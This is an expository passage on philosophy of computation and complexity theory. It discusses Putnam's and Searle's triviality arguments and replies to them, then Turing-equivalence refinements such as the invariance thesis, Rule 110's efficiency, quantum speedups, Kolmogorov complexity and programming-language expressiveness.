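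The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a rock to show how little the simple mapping account requires. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if each output becomes the next input, the gate produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1 as it warms, so on this account it implements the NOT gate.

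We can make the rock do arithmetic in the same way. Eliasmith's adding machine takes 14 steps to turn 110111 into 11111, so it passes through 15 configurations, including the first. If the rock warms by 14 degrees, we can label its 15 temperatures with these configurations in order, and the rock has added 2 and 3. The machine also takes 14 steps to add 4 and 1, so with a second set of labels, the rock has also added 4 and 1 that morning.

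The simple mapping account lets us choose new labels for every run. Boker and Dershowitz's definition of simulation would not allow this, because it requires a single encoding for all inputs.

### Putnam's argument

Ian Hinckfuss suggested that so much goes on among the molecules in a pail of water that, by chance, the water might briefly run a human being's program. Putnam removed the need for chance in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument before criticising it:

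1. Consider the complete physical state of a rock at each moment. Putnam argues that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same complete state twice, because gravity and radiation from natural clocks in its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Choose a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07, and divide it into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of all complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
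3. Choose a finite-state machine that receives no input. Putnam's example alternates between states A and B, so over seven stages it goes through ABABABA.
4. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Label a as A and b as B.
5. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock goes through abababa. This matches the machine, so the rock implements it.

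The same method works for any finite-state machine without inputs, any object that never repeats a state, and any length of time. Curtis-Trudel (2024) points out in *Computation in Context* that the argument uses hardly any facts about the rock. It needs only enough distinct physical states to map onto the machine's states, and it ignores what those physical states are like and how the rock's parts affect each other.

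An obvious objection is that "in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is not a genuine physical state. Godfrey-Smith makes a version of it by requiring states with the same label to be physically similar. Chalmers doesn't use this objection because nobody seems to have an objective test of which states are natural.

Putnam claims less for machines with inputs and outputs, because if a device has keys and a display, we can't decide afterwards that someone pressed a different key. He argues that any device with the right input–output behaviour implements every finite-state machine with that behaviour. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. If Putnam is right, a device wired to print 0 also implements the prime tester.

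This weaker result would still erase the distinction between the function a device computes and the procedure it uses. Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to carry out the right computation. If every device with the right behaviour carries out the right computation, functionalism reduces to the claim that having a mind depends only on behaviour.

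### Searle's wall

Searle similarly claimed that a wall is running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall is running every other program too. Searle didn't prove this. According to *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (Schweizer, 2019), Copeland supplied a proof but went on to reject the simple mapping account.

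Searle himself thought that a stricter definition could probably stop walls from running WordStar. The definition might require that the program's states be causally related, or that people be able to program the device. The deeper problem, he thought, is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". A voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. On this view, scientists could never discover that a brain is a computer, because they would have assigned the 0s and 1s themselves.

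Searle is right that people assign the labels, and their choice can affect which function a device computes. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the circuit computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap the labels, it computes OR, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 0.

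But the circuit limits which functions people can get from it by choosing labels. No way of naming the two voltages makes it compute exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. The circuit gives one answer for one of the four pairs of inputs and the other answer for the remaining three, whereas exclusive-or gives each answer for two pairs. Searle's claim that the wall runs WordStar requires labels with no such limits.

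### What would have happened otherwise

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, also by Schweizer, lists twelve philosophers who have answered Putnam and Searle by adding conditions to the simple mapping account. The most common condition concerns what the object would have done in other circumstances.

For Chalmers, a rule such as "A leads to B" means that if the system were in a state labelled A, however it had got there, it would go into one labelled B. The warming rock fails this test because in the evening a rock at temperature T cools to T−1, which has no label, and on a cloudy morning it might stay at T for an hour. Putnam's rock fails too, because a gust of wind at 12:03 could have sent it into a state outside all seven sets.

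A machine's table also contains rules that a particular run doesn't use. The machine that alternates between A and B might also have a rule that C leads to D. Putnam's labels cover only states that the rock went through, so nothing in the rock corresponds to C. The labels reproduce only a trace, which is the sequence of states in one run. Similarly, the wall's molecules might match a session in which someone typed "Dear Sir", but a word processor must also respond correctly to "Dear Madam".

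In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) defines computing as executing an algorithm and looks for a way to tell standard models of computation from nonstandard ones. His account requires the right counterfactuals, or truths about what the device would have done, and forbids labels made up after the event. If we fix the wall's labels at noon and then watch, we have no reason to expect the molecules to keep following WordStar.

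Chalmers repairs Putnam's argument and so shows that this reply is harder to complete than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably runs through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Radioactive decay might supply a clock, and a scratch could serve as a dial. Suppose also that a machine's rules make states A and B alternate and, separately, states C and D alternate. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's successive states A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, we label them C, D, C, D. If someone had set the dial to 2, the rock would have alternated between C and D, as the rules require. Chalmers concludes that any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state machine without inputs.

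Chalmers replies that machines without inputs are too simple to matter. Each state has only one successor, so the machine can never respond differently to different events. A machine with inputs can, but Putnam's argument can be partly repaired for this case too. Suppose a device always prints 0. If we add a dial and a recorder that stores every input received, we can label the recorder's contents with the states of a prime tester. All the counterfactuals about how those states would change given other inputs are then true. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for ordinary finite-state machines.

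Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, considers machines whose states have parts, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. To implement such a machine, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must affect each other as the rules require. He gives the example of a machine with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the rules specify what follows each of them. He estimates the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states obeys all these rules at less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

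A few false implementations remain possible in principle. Every part of such a system would have to record the whole previous state, so a system with three parts would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks a better definition should exclude even these systems, but leaves finding one as an open problem.

Schweizer asks how many counterfactuals a device must satisfy to implement a computation. A pocket calculator that accepts six digits can't add a million and a million. No physical device implements addition if it has to handle every input, but any lower cut-off seems arbitrary, and a single correct run is just the smallest one. One answer is that the calculator implements a smaller abstract machine, which only adds numbers of up to six digits. The calculator gets all 10¹² of these sums right under labels fixed in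 advance, while each set of labels for the warming rock covers only one sum.

Mark Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) argues only that every open system implements the trace of a machine's run over a limited time. Chalmers can accept that, and whether a trace is enough matters mainly in arguments about consciousness. Schweizer also cites later work by Bishop that extends Putnam's method to any finite set of alternatives chosen beforehand, but someone has to work out what the machine would do in each case before writing the labels.

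Schweizer's other example is a person who works through a Turing machine's table and draws the tape after each step. One drawing doesn't cause the next, yet the series is a correct computation, which we can check without knowing how it was produced. But the drawings alone are a record of a computation. The system that includes the person does have the causal connections, because the person looks at the previous drawing before making the next one, and would have drawn something else if the previous drawing had been different.

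### The work hidden in the labels

Computer scientists have a different complaint about Putnam's labels. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) illustrates the argument with a waterfall. Suppose the waterfall can start in any of n states, s₁ to sₙ, and each leads to a different final state, t₁ to tₙ. Let σ be any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to n. If we label each starting state sᵢ with i and each final state tᵢ with σ(i), the waterfall computes σ. The numbers could stand for anything, so σ might describe the workings of a chess program.

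Aaronson then asks how we could use the waterfall to choose a chess move. We would have to translate the board position into a starting state of the water, let the water fall, and read a good move from the final state. With any reasonable way of describing the water, the translation procedure would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem by itself. Aaronson conjectures that, for any chess program that can consult a waterfall, there is an equally good program that uses similar amounts of time and memory without consulting one.

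Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have faced the same difficulty. They call a problem "complete" for a class if a translator with access to its answers can solve every other problem in the class. One class contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a power of the input's length. If the translator may also use polynomial time, every problem in this class is complete, because the translator can ignore the answers and solve any other problem in the class itself. Theorists therefore restrict the translator, usually to an amount of memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, this is a small multiple of 20 bits.

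Aaronson makes the same point about waterfalls. Saying that a waterfall's activity is equivalent to playing chess is meaningful only if we can translate between the two with a method that could not itself play chess or simulate the waterfall.

Aaronson's conjecture is very plausible, but it is unproven and relies on a "reasonable" description of the waterfall's states. It also doesn't exclude the original rock, whose temperatures we can label 0 or 1 just by checking whether the number of degrees above T is even or odd. This labelling takes no significant computation, but neither does a NOT gate. The counterfactual reply excludes the warming rock more easily, while Aaronson's reply is most effective against the claim that a wall performs a difficult computation.

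David Manheim's forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a similar argument with a list of whole numbers. We can match step 1 of any program with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2, and so on. By Putnam's reasoning, the list then implements the program. But, as with the digits of pi, someone must already have run the program, so the computation happens in that run and not in the list.

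Commenters disputed this. One, using a bag of popcorn in place of the rock, argued that the mapping does nothing to the popcorn. A brain can compute without anyone mapping its states, so the commenter argued that popcorn going through the right states should compute too, whether or not anyone writes the mapping down. Manheim answered that it doesn't matter how long ago someone did the computing. Nerve impulses take milliseconds to reach a writer's fingers, but that delay doesn't mean the fingers are doing the thinking.

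The commenter has found a gap, because Putnam claimed only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could construct it. But a definition can limit which mappings count. Some philosophers prefer the mapping that allows the shortest program to turn a physical description of the object into a computational one. Whether a mapping has a short description doesn't depend on whether anyone has written it down. For a long and complicated computation, the labels on a rock amount to a list of every step, whereas the labels on a chip can be as short as "high voltage is 1, low voltage is 0".

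Manheim also argued that matching numbers to the steps of every Turing machine would require solving the halting problem. Another commenter asked why the argument couldn't use only machines that are known to halt. Even that restriction is unnecessary, since anyone can label a machine's first thousand steps by running it for that long, without knowing whether it will ever stop. Manheim's main argument doesn't depend on the claim about the halting problem. A different commenter thought "refuting" was too strong a word, since it is still hard to say objectively what a system computes. Manheim partly agreed, but still held that the specific claims about walls and popcorn are wrong.

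### States that reveal too much

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini try to replace these separate replies with a single account in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their robust mapping account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, has three conditions. The system must have physical states for every value of every variable in the computation. Its physical changes must match the computational ones. Each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as its label does.

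The warming rock breaks the last condition. If we know only that its label is 0, its temperature could be T or T+2. If we know that the temperature is T+2, we also know that this is the second 0 and that one step remains. If the four temperatures are equally likely, the label gives us one bit of information about how far the run has gone, and the temperature gives us two. The extra bit shows that the rock's state holds information that the NOT gate's state doesn't. In a real gate, slightly different voltages can all count as 0, and knowing the exact voltage shouldn't help us predict what the gate will do next.

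Putnam's labels fail for the same reason. Each complete state of his rock occurs only once, so the state reveals the exact moment in the run. Anderson and Piccinini argue that their conditions also achieve the aims of the other replies: labels that people don't invent afterwards, correct counterfactuals, and physical similarity among states with the same label.

The last condition, applied strictly, might exclude some real computers. The electric charge in a laptop's memory cells leaks away, and the machine restores it many times a second. The exact charge in a cell therefore indicates roughly how long ago the machine last restored it, information that the label 1 does not include. A defender could reply that the extra information is not about the course of the program, or that the condition allows small departures, though someone would then have to decide how small.

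### Devices whose job is to compute

On the mechanistic account, which Piccinini has developed since 2007, a system computes only if computing is its function. Its parts must be organised to perform that function, and the rules they follow must be medium-independent, meaning that they could apply equally to voltages, cogs or water pressure. A rock doesn't compute because it has no function. A stomach has a function, but not a medium-independent one, because a stomach that broke down no food would not be digesting, however well its parts imitated the pattern of digestion.

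The mechanistic account makes sense of mistakes. If a faulty calculator shows 6 for 2 + 3, most people would say it got the sum wrong, but on a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts making sense of such errors as a possible advantage of the mechanistic account, because engineers work hard to prevent them.

The main difficulty is explaining where functions come from. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, call it a "heroic" assumption that anyone can develop an adequate theory of functions that exist objectively in nature. Schweizer argues that no such functions exist. A calculator has a function because people intend it to add, but evolution has no intentions. Suppose a device adds correctly in 50,000 tests and then starts giving wrong answers for larger numbers. Schweizer thinks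 no fact about the device determines whether it is adding badly or computing a different function well.

This objection does little to weaken the mechanistic account of calculators, because what their designers intended is a fact. It matters more for brains, which nobody designed. The mechanistic account of brains therefore depends on a theory of biological function that is about as controversial as the account of computation it is meant to support.

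Other philosophers say a system computes only if its states represent something. Jerry Fodor summed up this semantic account as "no computation without representation". The account excludes rocks if representations are rare, but not if anything that carries information counts as a representation. Chalmers objects that a Turing machine with a randomly chosen table need not have any sensible interpretation, yet someone could build one. Campbell and Yang find the account circular as an explanation of minds, because in the version they discuss, an intelligent interpreter has to supply the meaning.

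### Everything computes something

Several philosophers who reject unlimited pancomputationalism accept a limited version, in which every system performs one or a few computations. Chalmers, for example, holds that every object implements a machine with a single state, and that most implement one that alternates between two. He regards this as harmless because very few objects implement any particular complicated computation.

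Critics say that if even digestion is a computation, there is nothing special about saying that thinking is one. Chalmers replies that a stomach implements some computation, but a laptop could implement the same one without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion. By contrast, according to the computational theory of mind, the right computation is what makes a process thinking. The theory may be false, but it isn't trivial, because not every process is defined by the computation it implements.

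Campbell and Yang defend an even more generous view, on which the solar system computes the laws of motion. Its input is the positions, speeds and masses of the planets and other bodies at one time, and its output is their arrangement at a later time. The counterfactuals also hold, because if the planets had started elsewhere, they would have ended up where the laws say. Copeland had argued that the solar system doesn't compute, because it has no architecture that could execute an algorithm, such as registers whose bits it can shift to the right. Campbell and Yang argue that on his account the solar system does compute, as does every other deterministic system, so the simpler counterfactual account is preferable.

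They admit this doesn't match the everyday use of "compute", which covers phones and calculators but not puddles. They want a technical notion for a theory of mind, and for that purpose they don't mind if it applies to puddles.

A remaining problem is that, even on the limited view, each object performs a great many computations. Scientists can model one galaxy using grids with different cell sizes, time steps and rules. If each model describes a computation that the galaxy performs, the galaxy performs them all at once. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, examines whether any theory of implementation can avoid the related result that one physical system simultaneously implements several complex machines. Chalmers accepts that a system may implement many computations, as when a desktop computer runs a text editor and a clock program together, but adds that whether it implements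 any given one is still an objective question.

### Does the unlimited view make computation trivial?

Curtis-Trudel defends computational descriptions without rejecting the unlimited view, using an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks "How many?", you can't answer until you know what to count. There are 52 cards but one pack, and you could get many other numbers by counting halves or quarters of cards. Yet nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because once you know the question is about cards, 52 is the only right answer.

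Curtis-Trudel also treats implementation as a relation between a physical system, a computation and a labelling scheme. Once someone has fixed a scheme, they have to measure a circuit to find out whether it computes AND. Engineers have good reasons to choose one scheme over another, since they design chips to settle at two distinct voltages and want to read the results. The rock may run every program under some scheme or other, but nobody is asking what it computes under those schemes.

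In an exchange on The Brains Blog, Anderson and Piccinini replied that the comparison fails. Each way of dividing a pile of cards gives exactly one correct number, which is an objective fact about the pile. Putnam's labels, they say, describe nothing about the rock's physical structure. In their book, they compare unlimited pancomputationalism to the view that a block of marble already is every statue a sculptor could carve from it.

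Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and concludes that computation is a human convention, not a natural category. He thinks that other philosophers' extra conditions pick out useful mappings, not true implementations. A useful mapping lets us read off an answer that we didn't already know and didn't build into the labels. A calculator can give us such an answer, but the rock can't, because we had to know that 2 + 3 is 5 before we could label its last temperature.

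The two sides disagree about whether "the rock runs WordStar" is false or true but useless, but they agree that a computational description is informative when someone can fix the labels first and then learn something from what the object does. "This object runs some program under some labels" fails that test even if it is true, so it gives us no more information than the claim that a Turing machine could simulate the object.

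### Four objects compared

The table applies these accounts to a rock, a wall thermostat, a pocket calculator and a laptop. Philosophers in this debate write far more about rocks and computers than about thermostats, so the thermostat verdicts are inferred from the accounts' definitions. The first row ignores inputs and outputs, as Putnam's main argument does.

| What the account requires | Rock | Thermostat | Calculator | Laptop |
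|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any labels that match one run | runs every program | runs every program | runs every program | runs every program |
| Causal structure that supports counterfactuals | trivial computations only | a two-state machine | arithmetic | the programs it is running |
| Labels too simple to do the computation | nothing difficult | too simple to test | arithmetic | the programs it is running |
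| States that reveal no more than their labels | not a NOT gate | depends on its parts | arithmetic | the programs it is running |
| States that represent something | nothing, if representations are rare | perhaps a two-state machine | arithmetic | the programs it is running |
| The function of computing | nothing | probably nothing | arithmetic | the programs it is running |
| Labels that serve some purpose | anything, but uselessly | a two-state machine | arithmetic | the programs it is running |

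The thermostat is the hardest case. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch. The label "off" leaves out how far the strip has bent, and so how close the thermostat is to switching. For this reason, the robust mapping account would probably reject this device and accept an electronic one. On the mechanistic account, the thermostat's function is to control a heater, and whether this includes computing depends on how broadly we describe the function.

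On every account in the table except the first, both the calculator and the laptop compute. None of the conditions mentions the ability to run new programs, so they don't by themselves explain why people call the laptop a computer but not the simple calculator.

Chalmers suggests that implementing one computation doesn't make a thing a computer, because a computer has to be programmable. It must have parts that someone can set in different ways to make it implement different computations, such as the symbols on a universal Turing machine's tape. In the extreme case, it is universal. He adds that the definition of a computer would be vacuous if implementing some computation were enough.

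The mechanistic account also distinguishes programmable devices from those whose wiring fixes what they compute. The causal and robust mapping accounts are compatible with this distinction, since we can ask which computations a device would implement if someone changed its settings. There is no such distinction under the simple mapping account, because making an object programmable adds nothing if it already runs every program. Someone has to change a laptop's state to make it run a different program, but can make a rock run one just by changing the labels assigned to the rock's states.

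## How systems in the same class differ

A laptop, the Game of Life and the lambda calculus are all programmable, and if we ignore the limit on the laptop's memory, all three are Turing equivalent. This means that they can compute the same functions if time and memory don't matter. For office work, though, the Game of Life is no substitute for a laptop. Whether two systems are equivalent always depends on the purpose of the comparison, and other purposes need other relations, which divide the class of Turing equivalent systems in different ways.

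### One tape or two

A palindrome reads the same forwards and backwards, as 0110 does. A Turing machine with one tape can recognise palindromes by storing the first symbol in its state, erasing it from the tape, and moving to the far end to compare it with the last symbol. It erases that symbol too, then returns and repeats the process with what remains. For n symbols, this takes about n²/2 steps, nearly all of which just move the head between the two ends. A machine with two tapes can copy the input to the second tape, return one head to the start, and then compare the two copies while the heads move in opposite directions. This takes about 3n steps.

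Computer scientists leave out the constants and say that the first method takes on the order of n² steps and the second takes on the order of n. For a million symbols at a billion steps a second, n² steps take about 17 minutes and n steps take a millisecond.

Frederick Hennie proved in 1965 that a better table of rules would not remove the one-tape machine's disadvantage in recognizing palindromes. Consider inputs that consist of a word of 1,000 binary digits, then 1,000 zeros, then the same word reversed. Each boundary between two squares among the zeros has a list of the states in which the head crosses it. If two different words produced the same list at some boundary, we could join the left part of one input to the right part of the other, and the machine would accept the result, although it is not a palindrome. So no two words can share a list at that boundary. A machine with 15 states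 has fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of under 250 crossings, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ words. For at least one word, the head therefore crosses each of about 1,000 boundaries at least 250 times, which takes at least about 250,000 steps. Doubling all the lengths quadruples this minimum.

A single tape can hold the contents of several tapes side by side, so a one-tape machine can imitate a multi-tape machine in roughly the square of the number of steps. The slowdown from having only one tape is therefore never much worse than quadratic. Cuffaro mentions early work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns on this gap in *Universality, Invariance, and the Foundations of Computational Complexity*.

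### Polynomial slowdown

Complexity theorists usually ignore the difference between n steps and n² steps. They call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and inefficient if the number of steps grows exponentially. Programmers expect an efficient program to stay efficient when it calls an efficient subroutine, and this definition meets that expectation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains how this standard led Peter van Emde Boas to the invariance thesis, which holds that all reasonable models of computation can simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. For example, a random access machine, like an ordinary computer, can go straight to any memory location, while a Turing machine's head has to move there square by square. Yet a Turing machine can simulate a random access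 machine in about the cube of the number of steps the random access machine takes. The thesis concerns whether two machines can solve the same problems efficiently, and doesn't distinguish a machine that takes a thousand steps from one that takes a billion, which is a thousand cubed.

It also excludes some Turing-equivalent systems, such as the two-counter machine, which stores numbers as exponents. To raise the exponent of 2 from 100 to 101, the machine has to double a counter that holds at least 2¹⁰⁰, and it can change a counter by only 1 at a time. At a billion steps a second, this one addition would take at least 40 trillion years.

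Other systems are excluded because they seem too fast. In 1974 researchers found that a random access machine that multiplies numbers of any size in one step is as powerful as a machine with a huge number of parallel processors. Starting with 2, it can produce a number with more than 10¹⁵ binary digits in 50 steps by squaring repeatedly. Theorists therefore stopped counting this model as reasonable. Van Emde Boas acknowledged that people adjust the meaning of "reasonable" in this way, so that the thesis works as a rule for sorting machines and no discovery will refute it.

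The lambda calculus seems to have the same fault if each substitution counts as one step, because an expression can grow to a size of about 2ⁿ in about n steps, then discard almost everything and return "true". A Turing machine that copied out every substitution would need exponential time. It could store pointers to repeated parts instead, but pointers take up memory, and each one must be longer when there are more of them. In *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space*, Forster, Kunze and Roth (2019) combine the two methods for a version of the calculus that resembles many functional programming languages. Their simulation copies substitutions until the expression is large enough to leave room for the pointers, then switches to pointers. They prove that this version satisfies both halves of the invariance thesis for computations with yes-or-no answers.

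### How fast is Rule 110?

Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal showed which functions it can compute, but not how fast. The proof relied on an older method of turning Turing machines into tag systems, which represented the contents of the tape as a number of strokes. A tape with 100 binary symbols can stand for any number up to about 2¹⁰⁰, so the tag system might need that many strokes. People therefore thought that Rule 110 needed exponentially more time than the machines it simulates.

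Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that polynomial time is enough, a result that Cook called surprising in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*. The difficulty was that a tag system reads only the front of its row, so it has no obvious way to find the symbols next to the Turing machine's head. Neary and Woods found an efficient way to do this without writing numbers in strokes. In *Small weakly universal Turing machines*, they gave the time for simulating t steps as order t³ log t and said they could improve it to t² log t. If t is 1,000, t³ log t is about 10¹⁰ (using base-two logarithms), whereas 2ᵗ is about 10³⁰¹.

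The improvement also applied to existing systems that simulate tag systems, without any change to them. Hava Siegelmann and Maurice Margenstern had designed one such system, a neural network with nine neurons, and had warned that their result "proves only Turing universality" and did not make the network equivalent to a Turing machine in terms of complexity. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, point out that the network is in fact efficient, because tag systems are. Many of the smallest universal Turing machines also work by simulating tag systems. There is now little evidence that a very small universal machine must be exponentially slow, as had seemed to be the case for decades.

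For some cellular automata, we can predict the state after t steps without working through every step. Under Rule 90, for example, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start. Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110, by contrast, is P-complete, meaning that it is as hard to speed up with parallel processors as any problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that even a very large number of processors cannot dramatically speed up some of these problems. If they are right, Rule 110 has no general shortcut like the one for Rule 90.

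### Quantum computers

Quantum computers and Turing machines compute the same functions. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. An ordinary computer can simulate n qubits to any desired precision by storing 2ⁿ numbers, one for each arrangement of n zeros and ones, and updating them at every step. But simulating 50 qubits this way requires about 10¹⁵ numbers.

The best-known evidence that quantum computers are more efficient is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a certain number. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. The fastest known way to reverse this on an ordinary computer, the number field sieve, takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, though this estimate depends on unproved conjectures. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that takes only polynomial time.

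This doesn't prove that ordinary computers can't factor efficiently. No polynomial-time method for them is publicly known, but nobody has shown that none exists. Proposed factors are easy to check by multiplying them, so a proof that ordinary computers can't find them efficiently would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open in early December 2026.

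Quantum computers don't speed everything up this much. To search N possibilities with no structure to exploit, a quantum computer needs about √N steps, and theorists have proved that it can't do better. A search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, which is far fewer than a classical computer needs, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

If quantum computers count as reasonable machines and factoring is hard for ordinary ones, the invariance thesis is false. Some writers have concluded that complexity theory needs new foundations. Cuffaro disagrees, arguing that the theory is meant to guide people in practice and can do so by comparing several kinds of machine. The main designs for universal quantum computers can all solve the same problems in polynomial time, so they form an equivalence class of their own. Ordinary and quantum computers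 can compute the same things, but they probably differ in what they can compute efficiently.

### The length of a program

Kolmogorov complexity measures how complicated a single object is. For a string of symbols, it is the length of the shortest program that prints the string on some fixed universal machine. A short program can print a million zeros, but for most strings of a million random digits, no program is much shorter than one that contains the string itself.

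The answer depends on the machine, but in 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov proved that this dependence is limited. If K_U(x) is the complexity of x on a suitable universal machine U, and K_V(x) is its complexity on any other machine V, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

The constant c is the length of a program that makes U imitate V. If we put that program in front of any program for V, U prints the string that V would print. If V is also universal in this way, the reverse holds with another constant, so the length of a string's shortest program differs between the two machines by at most a fixed number of bits.

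That number may be large. If c is 100,000 bits, it is at most 0.01% of the complexity of a string that needs a billion bits, but we can't use the theorem to determine which of two 1,000-bit strings is simpler. We can even choose a universal machine that makes a given string simple. Suppose V prints the complete works of Shakespeare if its program begins with 0, and otherwise ignores the first digit and runs the rest as U would. The complete works then have a one-bit program on V, and every program for U becomes only one bit longer.

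Kolmogorov's theorem requires more than Turing completeness. A machine that requires every digit of its program to appear twice is still Turing complete, but its programs are twice as long, and no fixed constant bounds the extra length. Demski's distinction between complete and universal machines, described earlier, depends on the same difference between adding a constant to a program's length and multiplying the length by a constant.

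Program length also has little to do with speed. For example, a string of a trillion digits can record which of the first trillion Turing machines halt on a blank tape. A program can print this string using a fixed set of instructions and a 40-bit number that gives how many of those machines halt. It runs them all in parallel until that many have stopped, then marks the rest as running forever. But some of the machines might run for an unimaginably long time before they halt, so the short program would be useless to anyone who wanted the string.

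### What a programming language can express

Programmers often say that one language is more expressive than another, even when both are Turing equivalent and so compute the same functions. The computer scientist Matthias Felleisen defined this idea exactly in *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages* (1991).

Felleisen asks whether programmers can add a feature to a language by local rewriting, which means replacing each use of the feature with a fixed pattern and leaving the rest of the program alone. For example, a loop that repeats ten times can be rewritten as a loop that continues while a counter is below ten. A language with only the second kind of loop is less convenient but equally expressive. Writing an interpreter for the richer language doesn't count as local rewriting, because it turns the whole program into data for another program. Turing equivalence allows interpreters,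 so two languages can be Turing equivalent and still differ in expressive power in Felleisen's sense.

One way to show that a feature really adds something is to find two expressions that are interchangeable without it but distinguishable with it. In a language where variables never change their values, f(0) + f(0) and 2 × f(0) always give the same result. If the language also has assignment, which lets a program change a stored value, f can count its calls and return 1 the first time and 2 the second. Then f(0) + f(0) gives 3, while 2 × f(0) gives 2.

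It follows that no local rewriting can replace assignment. Two programs that use assignment can give different results even if they differ only in that one contains f(0) + f(0) where the other contains 2 × f(0). A local rewriting that removed assignment would leave both expressions unchanged, since neither uses assignment itself. The rewritten programs would therefore still differ only in these expressions, and without assignment they must give the same result. So the rewriting would change the result of at least one of the original programs.

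A programmer can still get the effect of assignment by passing the stored values into and out of every function, but this means reorganising the whole program. Felleisen's relation measures whether someone can translate a program piece by piece, not which language is better to work in. The same example shows that assignment has a drawback, because a reader of the richer language can no longer assume that f(0) + f(0) equals 2 × f(0).

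### Simulating how something grows

A similar question arises for systems that build things. In the 1990s Erik Winfree devised a mathematical model, inspired by DNA, of tiles that assemble themselves. Growth starts from a seed, and a tile can attach wherever the glues on its sides match those of its neighbours strongly enough. In a cooperative system, some tiles attach only if they match on two sides at once, while in a noncooperative system one matching side is always enough.

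A set of tiles is intrinsically universal for a class of tile systems if it can simulate every system in the class, given a suitable seed. The simulation must use a block of tiles for each original tile, and the blocks must be able to grow in the same ways as the original tiles. David Doty and colleagues proved in 2012 that a single set of cooperative tiles can simulate every tile system in Winfree's model. In 2014 Pierre-Étienne Meunier and colleagues proved that no set of noncooperative tiles can do this, even in three dimensions, although three-dimensional noncooperative tiles can simulate every Turing machine.

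The two results are compatible because a Turing machine only has to produce the right answer. Noncooperative tiles could run a program that describes what a cooperative system would build, but they could not always grow in the same way. In a cooperative system, a tile can fill the gap between two growing arms only after both arms have arrived, whereas a noncooperative tile can attach as soon as it matches one of them.

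According to Cotler and colleagues, the global universality that guarantees self-replication in cellular automata is also a form of intrinsic universality. Rule 110 can simulate every Turing machine, but nobody knows whether it can support self-replication. The relevant test of whether one system can reproduce another's behaviour part by part is therefore intrinsic universality, not Turing completeness.

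### Why complexity matters to philosophers

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether problems are computable and too little to how much time and memory they take. Nearly all the problems people want to solve are computable, so computability rarely distinguishes between them. The difference between n and 2n steps depends too much on details of the machine to matter much philosophically. But the gap between polynomial and exponential time is so large that Aaronson treats it as a difference in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

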